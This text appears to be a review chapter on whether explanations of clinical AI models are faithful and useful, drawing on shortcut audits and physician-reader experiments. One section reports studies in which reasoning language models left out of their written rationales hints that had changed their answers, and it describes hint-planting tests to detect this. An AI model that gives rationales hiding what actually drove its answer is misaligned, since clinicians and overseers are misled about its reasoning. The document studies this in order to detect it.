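2. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a broad family, such as most neural networks, whose predictions can vary freely for inputs close to the patient's. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution values may do no better than random guessing at how a small change in an input would affect the prediction.

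This result describes the worst case, and there are clear ways to avoid it. If the physician knows that the risk can only rise with lactate, the number becomes much more informative. An interpretable model such as an additive score also avoids the problem, because the physician can see the whole curve. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's values need not add up to the prediction, but this doesn't make LIME reliable. Anyone with access to the model can also change the potassium level and run it again, which answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the question is clear. This is a reason for hospitals to use software that lets clinicians change a value and see the new risk.

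### Tests of written rationales

A language model's rationale has no pixels to delete, but researchers can test it by planting a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with an added hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, and doesn't do so without the hint, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the rationale mentions the hint:

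share of admissions = switched answers whose rationale mentions the hint / all switched answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering mention the hints they use. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these percentages can't be applied to current models. The tests still show that a long, detailed rationale can leave out something that changed the answer.

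The test is easy to apply to medicine. A researcher could take a case description that leads a model to diagnose pneumonia and add a note that the referring physician suspects a pulmonary embolism. If the diagnosis changes to embolism but the rationale cites only the patient's fast pulse and low oxygen, the physician reading it will think the model reached the diagnosis independently, when it actually repeated a colleague's suspicion. The physician may then treat the model's answer as a second opinion. Changing the patient's sex or insurance status instead of adding the note would test for influences that a rationale should never omit.

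A second test removes a finding that the rationale cites. If a model cites a raised white cell count as its reason for diagnosing an infection, the researcher can set the count to normal and see whether the diagnosis changes. One unchanged diagnosis proves little, because fever and a cough may be enough to support it. If the model's diagnoses almost never change when the cited findings do, its rationales are probably not faithful.

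Both tests can detect omissions and false reasons, but neither can show that a rationale is complete. Afroogh and colleagues treat completeness as separate from faithfulness and define it as whether an explanation gives enough detail to understand what the model does. A rationale may omit the colleague's note and still cite findings that did affect the answer. Even if it discloses the note's influence, it may leave out another factor that nobody thought to test.

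### Whether an imperfect explanation can still help

Defenders of these methods can reply that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg, who distinguished it from plausibility, also argue against treating it as all or nothing. Physicians use many imperfect tests, and a heatmap that is usually right might still direct attention to a lesion or expose a fault.

Some laboratory results support this reply. On the CheXpert images, the heatmap matched the radiologists' outlines better when the network was more confident, although the correlation was weak (0.29 over all ten findings). *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma from retinal photographs and found a similar pattern. For eyes with glaucoma, most heatmaps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria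 would suggest. The networks were less accurate on images from other sources, and this agreement disappeared even where the loss of accuracy was small. A strange heatmap may therefore be a warning that the image differs from those used to train the software.

To show that the warning is useful, a researcher would have to test whether heatmaps separate right outputs from wrong ones better than the model's own probability does. If the probability works equally well, software could display that number instead, which clinicians also ask for. To test whether heatmaps help with debugging, a researcher could plant faults in networks, for example by adding a marker to the corner of every diseased training image. If heatmaps help, developers who have them should find more of the faults, or find them sooner, than developers who have only the images and outputs.

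Testing claims about how explanations affect clinicians requires an experiment in which everyone sees the same AI outputs and only the explanations differ. The experiment should include cases where the AI is wrong and report the effect on those separately. As in the randomisation test, a third group could see heatmaps from a network with random weights. If this group improved as much as clinicians with the real heatmaps, the benefit would come from something other than information about the model, perhaps from taking a second look at the image.

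## Faults in clinical models that explanations exposed or missed

The best argument for explaining clinical AI is that an explanation can reveal a faulty model before it harms patients. Researchers have found serious faults this way in a risk score, chest X-ray models and skin cancer apps. Each time, they examined the whole model or many of its outputs and needed medical knowledge to recognise the fault.

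### Asthma in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But another program learned readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

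The rule fit the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that patients with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule could have sent these patients home without the treatment that lowered their risk of death.

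The project team rejected the neural networks. Nobody had seen the asthma rule in them, but the team assumed they had learned it because they were trained on the same data. The team could easily have corrected the asthma problem alone, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. It worried more about similar patterns it didn't know of. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to predict a lower risk for them. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could change its weight for asthma by hand.

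About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 readable graphs, 46 for single predictors and 10 for pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two patterns, which probably had the same cause as the asthma pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had learned the chest pain pattern too. The heart rate graph also exposed a problem in the data, which contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had coded every normal rate as zero.

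A physician could probably read 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the same team also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They examined its predictions for three patients rather than trying to review every term. An interpretable model can therefore contain faults that nobody has looked for.

Correcting the asthma graph also takes judgement. Deleting it would treat patients with asthma as having average risk, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the expert couldn't estimate the increase from the data, because most of these patients received intensive care.

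A standard accuracy test would not have found this fault. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so the model scores better for having learned the pattern, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. Validation at another hospital might also have missed the fault if that hospital treated asthma aggressively. Caruana considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, and it is dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

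### COVID-19 models that relied on X-ray markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, all treated as negative, with 408 positive ones from publications and websites. Any difference between the two sources, such as lettering style, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

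The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did poorly on the first dataset too. Simpler models showed the same drop, and it persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

DeGrave and colleagues then computed heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the laterality marker, the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. The generator changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the markers and borders too.

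They tested these clues by editing the images. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of the 1,000 random patches they swapped for comparison had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

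The audit took three researchers with training in computer science and medicine. Each network needed about five hours to train and each image generator about a week. External validation, which tested the networks on X-rays from elsewhere, had already shown that they were unreliable, but not why. It could also have overstated their performance, because networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and may pass an external test by using these as shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

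A developer can find some shortcuts without explaining the model. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each source, the differences in the markers were plainly visible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test a dataset for one type of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Such tests can only find the types of shortcut their designers thought of.

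Heatmaps can also miss this kind of fault. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes another COVID-19 model whose heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important, but its developers found through experiments that differences between the source databases had biased it.

### Skin-lesion classifiers and generated images

A heatmap that covers a mole doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its colour, its texture or the lighting. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps already available to the public, and a later version of a third had approval for use in Europe. The audit appears in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023)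 and in the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. They designed the generators to change only features that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then compared the versions without knowing which was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later by choosing from a list compiled from those descriptions.

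The audit was slow because it needed ten generators, each of which took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, and many hours of expert review. The dermatologists examined 960 pairs, made from 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers. Every 20 pairs took about 30 minutes, so each dermatologist spent about 24 hours examining them, not counting the time they spent removing flawed images beforehand.

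Every classifier used darker pigmentation in the lesion, and all but one consistently treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had not been trained on such images. But the classifiers also responded to hair and to the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. Pinker skin made one classifier's output more benign and another's more malignant.

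The researchers tested the last finding by digitally changing the colour of 20,260 images, and the outputs shifted as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore affect the result. Some other features are harder to judge. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis.

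An external test pointed to part of the same problem. All five classifiers performed unsatisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which included many patients with dark skin and some rare conditions. An earlier study had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin. In the audit, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which suggests a possible reason. However, the images could not show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to dim lighting.

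This method can only find features that a dermatologist notices and can describe, so it may miss patterns that only a computer detects. It also requires access to the model, which the developers of several other prominent classifiers declined to provide. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents the audit as a way to let developers correct such problems, but the two apps had already been released when they were audited.

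### Audits since 2025

More recent work has found further shortcuts and tried to rely less on people suspecting them first. *Mask of Truth* (2025) used SHAP on chest X-rays and found that a model for detecting an enlarged heart used pacemakers as well as the heart. When the researchers removed the heart from the images, SHAP highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. They warn that explanations of single images may not reveal a shortcut that is spread across the whole picture, such as a particular scanner's noise pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, so a shortcut may be invisible even to someone looking in the right place.

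*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives part of the search for shortcuts to an AI agent. The researchers trained a network on 1,152 chest X-rays. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. One agent had to pick out the network's internal features that responded to tubes or drains. A second got no such hint and had to pick out any feature that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. The second task is closer to that of a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is.

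It can be hard to tell whether an explanation has exposed a fault, as a dental example shows. Orthodontists assign a bite to an Angle class according to how far forward the lower first molar sits relative to the upper one. *Deep learning for Angle classification based on intraoral photographs* (2026) applied three explanation methods to a network that does this from photographs. None showed it relying on the molars alone, and the neighbouring premolars also seemed to matter. Using the premolars could be sensible, because neighbouring teeth often share the same relationship, but it could also be a shortcut that fails in patients whose premolars have shifted or are missing. Testing the network on patients whose molars and premolars indicate different classes would answer this better than another heatmap.

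### Planted shortcuts that testers did not suspect

The researchers in these audits often had a reason to be suspicious, as DeGrave and colleagues did because they knew their COVID-19 images came from different sources. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations work without such a hint. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained sound networks that ignored the tag, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

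On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. The sound network did not use the tag, but its heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag therefore does not prove a fault, which is why it mattered that DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, it was hard to detect with any of the heatmap methods.

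A heatmap cannot highlight the tag on X-rays that don't have one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps on such X-rays and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert a developer to the fault. For three of the four methods, this conclusion is stronger than the similarity scores support. The scores were only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers regard as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. In practice, though, a developer has no sound network for comparison, and heatmaps can also differ between two networks trained in the same way.

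They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the result, and others saw the results of concept activation, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the tester supplies, such as "tag". The table shows the median ratings for the faulty classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

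| | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made participants doubt the classifier more, but only those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept activation explanations rejected it. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical, so the result is better evidence about developers than about physicians.

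*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common measure for different types of explanation and argues that some post hoc methods may reveal a shortcut that the user does not know about. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the methods used in two of the successful audits. The additive model's graphs showed the asthma pattern to anyone who read them, and the generated skin images let dermatologists describe differences that nobody had listed in advance. The evidence that explanations fail to reveal unknown shortcuts is strongest for heatmaps.

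### Many cases or one patient

A developer can collect thousands of explanations, look for a pattern and test it by editing images, but a clinician usually sees one patient's explanation for a few seconds and can't edit the image. In the skin audit, a dermatologist spent about 90 seconds on each pair, and the conclusions came from hundreds of pairs. A single heatmap that highlights a laterality marker could be a fluke, and the same faulty network could produce one that highlights the lung.

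A clinician can sometimes recognise a model's fault from the explanation for one patient if it uses familiar terms. A physician treating someone with asthma might well question an explanation that lists asthma as lowering the risk of death. The explanation for a patient without asthma would not reveal the fault, and a physician who noticed it could override only that patient's estimate. Faults are harder to recognise with images, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that heatmaps can hide a model's weaknesses when they match what a clinician expects to see.

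If overlapping teeth caused the mark on the disputed bitewing, the dentist can delete it, but that corrects only one reading. If the manufacturer collected several hundred deleted marks and checked them against clinical findings, it could compare how often the software is wrong on overlapping teeth and on clearly separated teeth. A large difference would expose the weakness even without a heatmap.

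## Experiments with physicians reading images

To test whether explanations help physicians, researchers give them images to diagnose, with and without AI, and count the correct answers. In most of these experiments, the AI's advice changed accuracy far more than the explanation that came with it. Accuracy rose when the advice was right and fell when it was wrong, and explanations usually did little to prevent the fall. Marks showing the location of a finding tended to help more than heatmaps, examples or text.

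### Separating the explanation from the advice

An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation if it has three arms: no AI, the AI's output alone, and the same output with an explanation. Comparing the first two arms gives the effect of the advice, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation.

Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly without AI, 78% with AI advice alone and 80% with AI advice and an explanation. The explanation adds 2 percentage points. A study that left out the advice-only arm would show a 10-point gain for "explainable AI", although 8 of those points came from the advice. If the study instead left out the arm without AI, it could still measure the 2 points but couldn't show whether the software helped physicians.

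Researchers need to include cases where the AI's advice is wrong and report those results separately. The order of the arms also matters, because if everyone reads without AI first and with explanations last, practice can improve the later results.

### Heatmaps for standard and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Every participant read some cases without AI. For other cases, 231 saw only an AI model's estimates and 226 saw the estimates with heatmaps.

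Each participant saw estimates from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, participants' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this figure in percentage points.

| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
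| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered physicians' accuracy by nearly four times as much as standard advice raised it, and heatmaps changed both effects only slightly. They added 1.5 percentage points with the standard model and recovered about 2.3 points with the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

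The heatmaps in this experiment could have warned participants that the biased models relied on features such as the patient's age rather than on disease in the lungs. Few participants seem to have used them that way. Most were not radiologists, and a physician has to know what a relevant area looks like to recognise an irrelevant one. Heatmaps also did not lead people to reject the faulty dog-breed classifier in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

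*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a larger benefit. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays using AI with or without a heatmap, and no group worked without AI. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by about 5 percentage points. The task may explain some of the difference. A lung lesion occupies one small area, so a bright spot shows the radiologist where to look, as a detection mark would, whereas the signs of heart failure are spread across the whole X-ray.

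### Skin lesions

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident but not clearly more accurate. The AI named the features that dermatologists themselves use to recognise melanoma and showed where they were on the lesion. More than a hundred dermatologists diagnosed lesions first without AI, then with AI but no explanations, and finally with both. Their balanced accuracy was about 66% without AI, 72% with AI alone and 73% with explanations, and the increase from 72% to 73% was not statistically significant. Adding explanations significantly increased both their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

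This pattern fits an explanation that is plausible but does little to help physicians tell right advice from wrong. Because the phases came in a fixed order, practice could explain some of the small gain in accuracy.

In a later experiment, explanations did not help clinicians. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities published the work in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes it. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions with the help of a model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation in the form of similar images, a heatmap or text from a language model, but clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

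Laypeople in the same study became more accurate with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. Their task, judging whether a mole was cancerous, differed from the clinicians' task, so the contrast between the groups may come partly from the task rather than from medical knowledge. Participants also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

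### Differences between individuals

Explanations can help some clinicians and hinder others, and an average can hide this difference. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images without AI, 65 with a prototype model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed heatmaps and the model's comparisons with training images.

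Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The explanation accounted for 1.4 days of the 9.2-day improvement, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimate every time.

Participants responded very differently to explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images when shown only its estimates and on 98% when explanations accompanied them. Another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some participants made larger errors when they saw explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinion of AI did not predict which participants these were. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation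 between rating and change in error was −0.74). But they gave this rating only after the experiment, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide in advance who should see explanations.

Self-reported trust did not rise. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, but the change was not statistically significant. Participants became significantly less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their practice, and their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 over the whole study. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match the way some participants judge fetal age by eye. If so, the explanations could accurately describe the model's comparisons and still lower trust, because the participants disagreed with its method.

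The experiment had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also compared the stages using a test meant for separate groups of people, although the same ten took part in every stage. This usually makes small changes harder to detect. The task was also unusual, because clinicians normally calculate fetal age from measurements and none of the participants had been trained to estimate it by eye.

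### Marks on brain scans

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to decide whether the patients in 50 head CT cases had bleeding inside the skull. The participants read every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan, in random order. Annotated advice brought the clearest benefit, making participants less likely to overrule the AI when it was right. It also improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with a haemorrhage.

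*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the trial's publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (trainees and physicians from other specialties), and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When the advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If a reader diagnosed 80% of such cases correctly without AI, this would raise the figure to 88%.

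That odds ratio compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction as well as that of the annotations. It also excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Participants rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the prediction alone, but it did not significantly shorten their reading time compared with reading without AI.

Although described as explainable AI, the trial's annotations are closer to detection marks, like the arrow on the disputed bitewing. A radiologist who knows where to look may easily confirm a bright patch of blood. The result is therefore good evidence that marking a finding helps, but only weak evidence that explaining the model does.

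### Boxes, similar images and text

Other experiments compared types of explanation but left out either a comparison arm or incorrect advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) varied whether diagnostic advice came with annotations on the X-ray and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest with annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI. Physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably, while radiologists benefited much less.

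All the advice in that experiment was correct, so agreeing with it was always right. The annotations may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or simply persuaded them to accept the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* quotes the researchers calling for work on how to present such advice while "minimizing blind over-reliance".

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Local explanations highlighted the relevant part of the patient's X-ray, while prototype explanations showed X-rays from other patients with the same diagnosis. The table shows how often physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

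| | Highlighted area | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The highlighted area gave physicians an advantage of 7.5 points when the advice was right and a disadvantage of 2.5 points when it was wrong, although the second difference could be due to chance. By the net-effect formula given earlier, the highlighted area would give higher accuracy overall as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. Physicians who saw it also spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to agree with the advice, whether right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues had no arm without an explanation, so the accuracy of about 25% on wrong advice can't be attributed to either type of explanation. The cases may have been difficult even without misleading advice.

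Written explanations can be more persuasive than visual ones. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They read 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in a random order. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The study did not test participants without AI.

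Written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format. Perhaps the heatmap let participants check whether the text described the highlighted area. Kayser and colleagues generated the heatmaps with Grad-CAM from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so even a coarse heatmap may be enough for this check.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7. This rating measures only whether the information is true of the patient, not faithfulness or plausibility. An explanation can contain correct observations about an X-ray even if the AI's diagnosis is wrong. The table shows the four combinations of correct or incorrect explanation and diagnosis, with the typical effect of each.

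| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Confusing: physicians doubt a correct suggestion | Convincing: physicians accept a correct suggestion |
| AI wrong | Revealing: physicians notice the mistake | Misleading: physicians accept the mistake |

In one of the study's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation misled participants into agreeing. In another, it correctly suggested aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but participants were less accurate with a poorly rated explanation than with the suggestion alone. The explanations therefore helped when their quality matched the quality of the diagnosis. Making explanations more accurate in general could make wrong diagnoses more convincing, unless the explanations remain visibly worse when the model is wrong.

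The chest X-ray survey by Wagner and Schlippe also suggests that the explanation format people prefer does not necessarily protect them from AI errors. Each of the 33 participants assessed one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each type of explanation, and they trusted half of the wrong ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Participants rated the combination of a box and a written report highest, but it still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses.

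In one example from the survey, the AI diagnosed a collapsed area of lung (atelectasis), but the accompanying report described a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A careful reader could tell from the text that something was wrong. Each format had only one wrong diagnosis, so the differences between formats may reflect how hard the individual X-rays were.

### Wrong suggestions without explanations

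Experiments with unexplained advice show how much harm explanations would have to prevent. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for how strongly an image suggests cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many of the last 40 mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

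| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not grade these mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point difference among the inexperienced does not exactly measure the harm from wrong advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* appraised nine studies of clinicians and AI in detail, including a mammography experiment on automation bias. It concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

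In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from mdbrain, a commercial AI product, and once without. Ten of the scans had a false mark, usually on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

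Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists confidently ruled out an aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of these places. With the false marks, they did so in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Board-certified radiologists confidently ruled out an aneurysm at 18 places without AI and 14 with the false marks, which was not a significant change. The most experienced group, specialists in neuroradiology, did so at 19 places in both cases.

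The same marks also helped the inexperienced group, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the fall was not statistically significant in such a small sample. All three groups read faster with AI.

Some of the software's influence came from legal concerns rather than misunderstanding. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. An explanation of the model would not remove that pressure, but it might help a radiologist give reasons in the report for dismissing the mark.

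Physicians can follow wrong advice whether they think it comes from a person or an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts. Some of the advice was deliberately inaccurate, and some was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy regardless of the label, even among radiologists, who rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI.

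### Ignoring correct advice

Physicians also lose accuracy by overruling an AI that is right. In the head CT trial, this reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did. The mix of cases may partly explain this. With 50 cases and advice that is right 80% of the time, a reader sees 40 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones. If the reader rejects 4 of the 40 and accepts 3 of the 10, rejecting right advice causes more errors, even though the reader is three times as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as to reject a right one.

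Medical professionals often reject correct AI advice in other tasks as well. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations in which more than 300 of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, in tasks that included knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. AI advice improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring the AI was a more common problem than relying on it too much.

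*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. It also found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same image. The same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

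An explanation might help with the second mistake if it showed that the AI had relied on the same shadow. It could also make the mistake worse, because a radiologist may take the highlighting of the suspicious area as confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues tested predictions and patient background information, so their results don't show which effect is more likely.

### Comparing the results

The table compares experiments by what the explanation added to the AI's advice. It leaves out the study by Prinster and colleagues, which had no arm with AI advice alone, and the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, which did not separately report decisions made without an explanation.

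| Experiment | Missing from the design | Explanation | What it added to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Nothing | Heatmap | 1.5 points with the standard model; 2.3 with biased models (not significant) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Random order | Named features and their location | About 1 point (not significant) |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Random order | Prototypes and heatmap | 1.4 days less error (not significant) |
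| Gaube and colleagues, head CT | Nothing | Marks on the scan | Fewer rejections of right advice |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* | No-AI arm | Heatmap | About 5 points |
| Gaube and colleagues, X-rays | No-AI arm and wrong advice | Marks on the X-ray | Higher accuracy, mainly among non-radiologists |
| Kayser and colleagues | No-AI arm | Text, heatmap or both | More over-reliance with text; best results with both |

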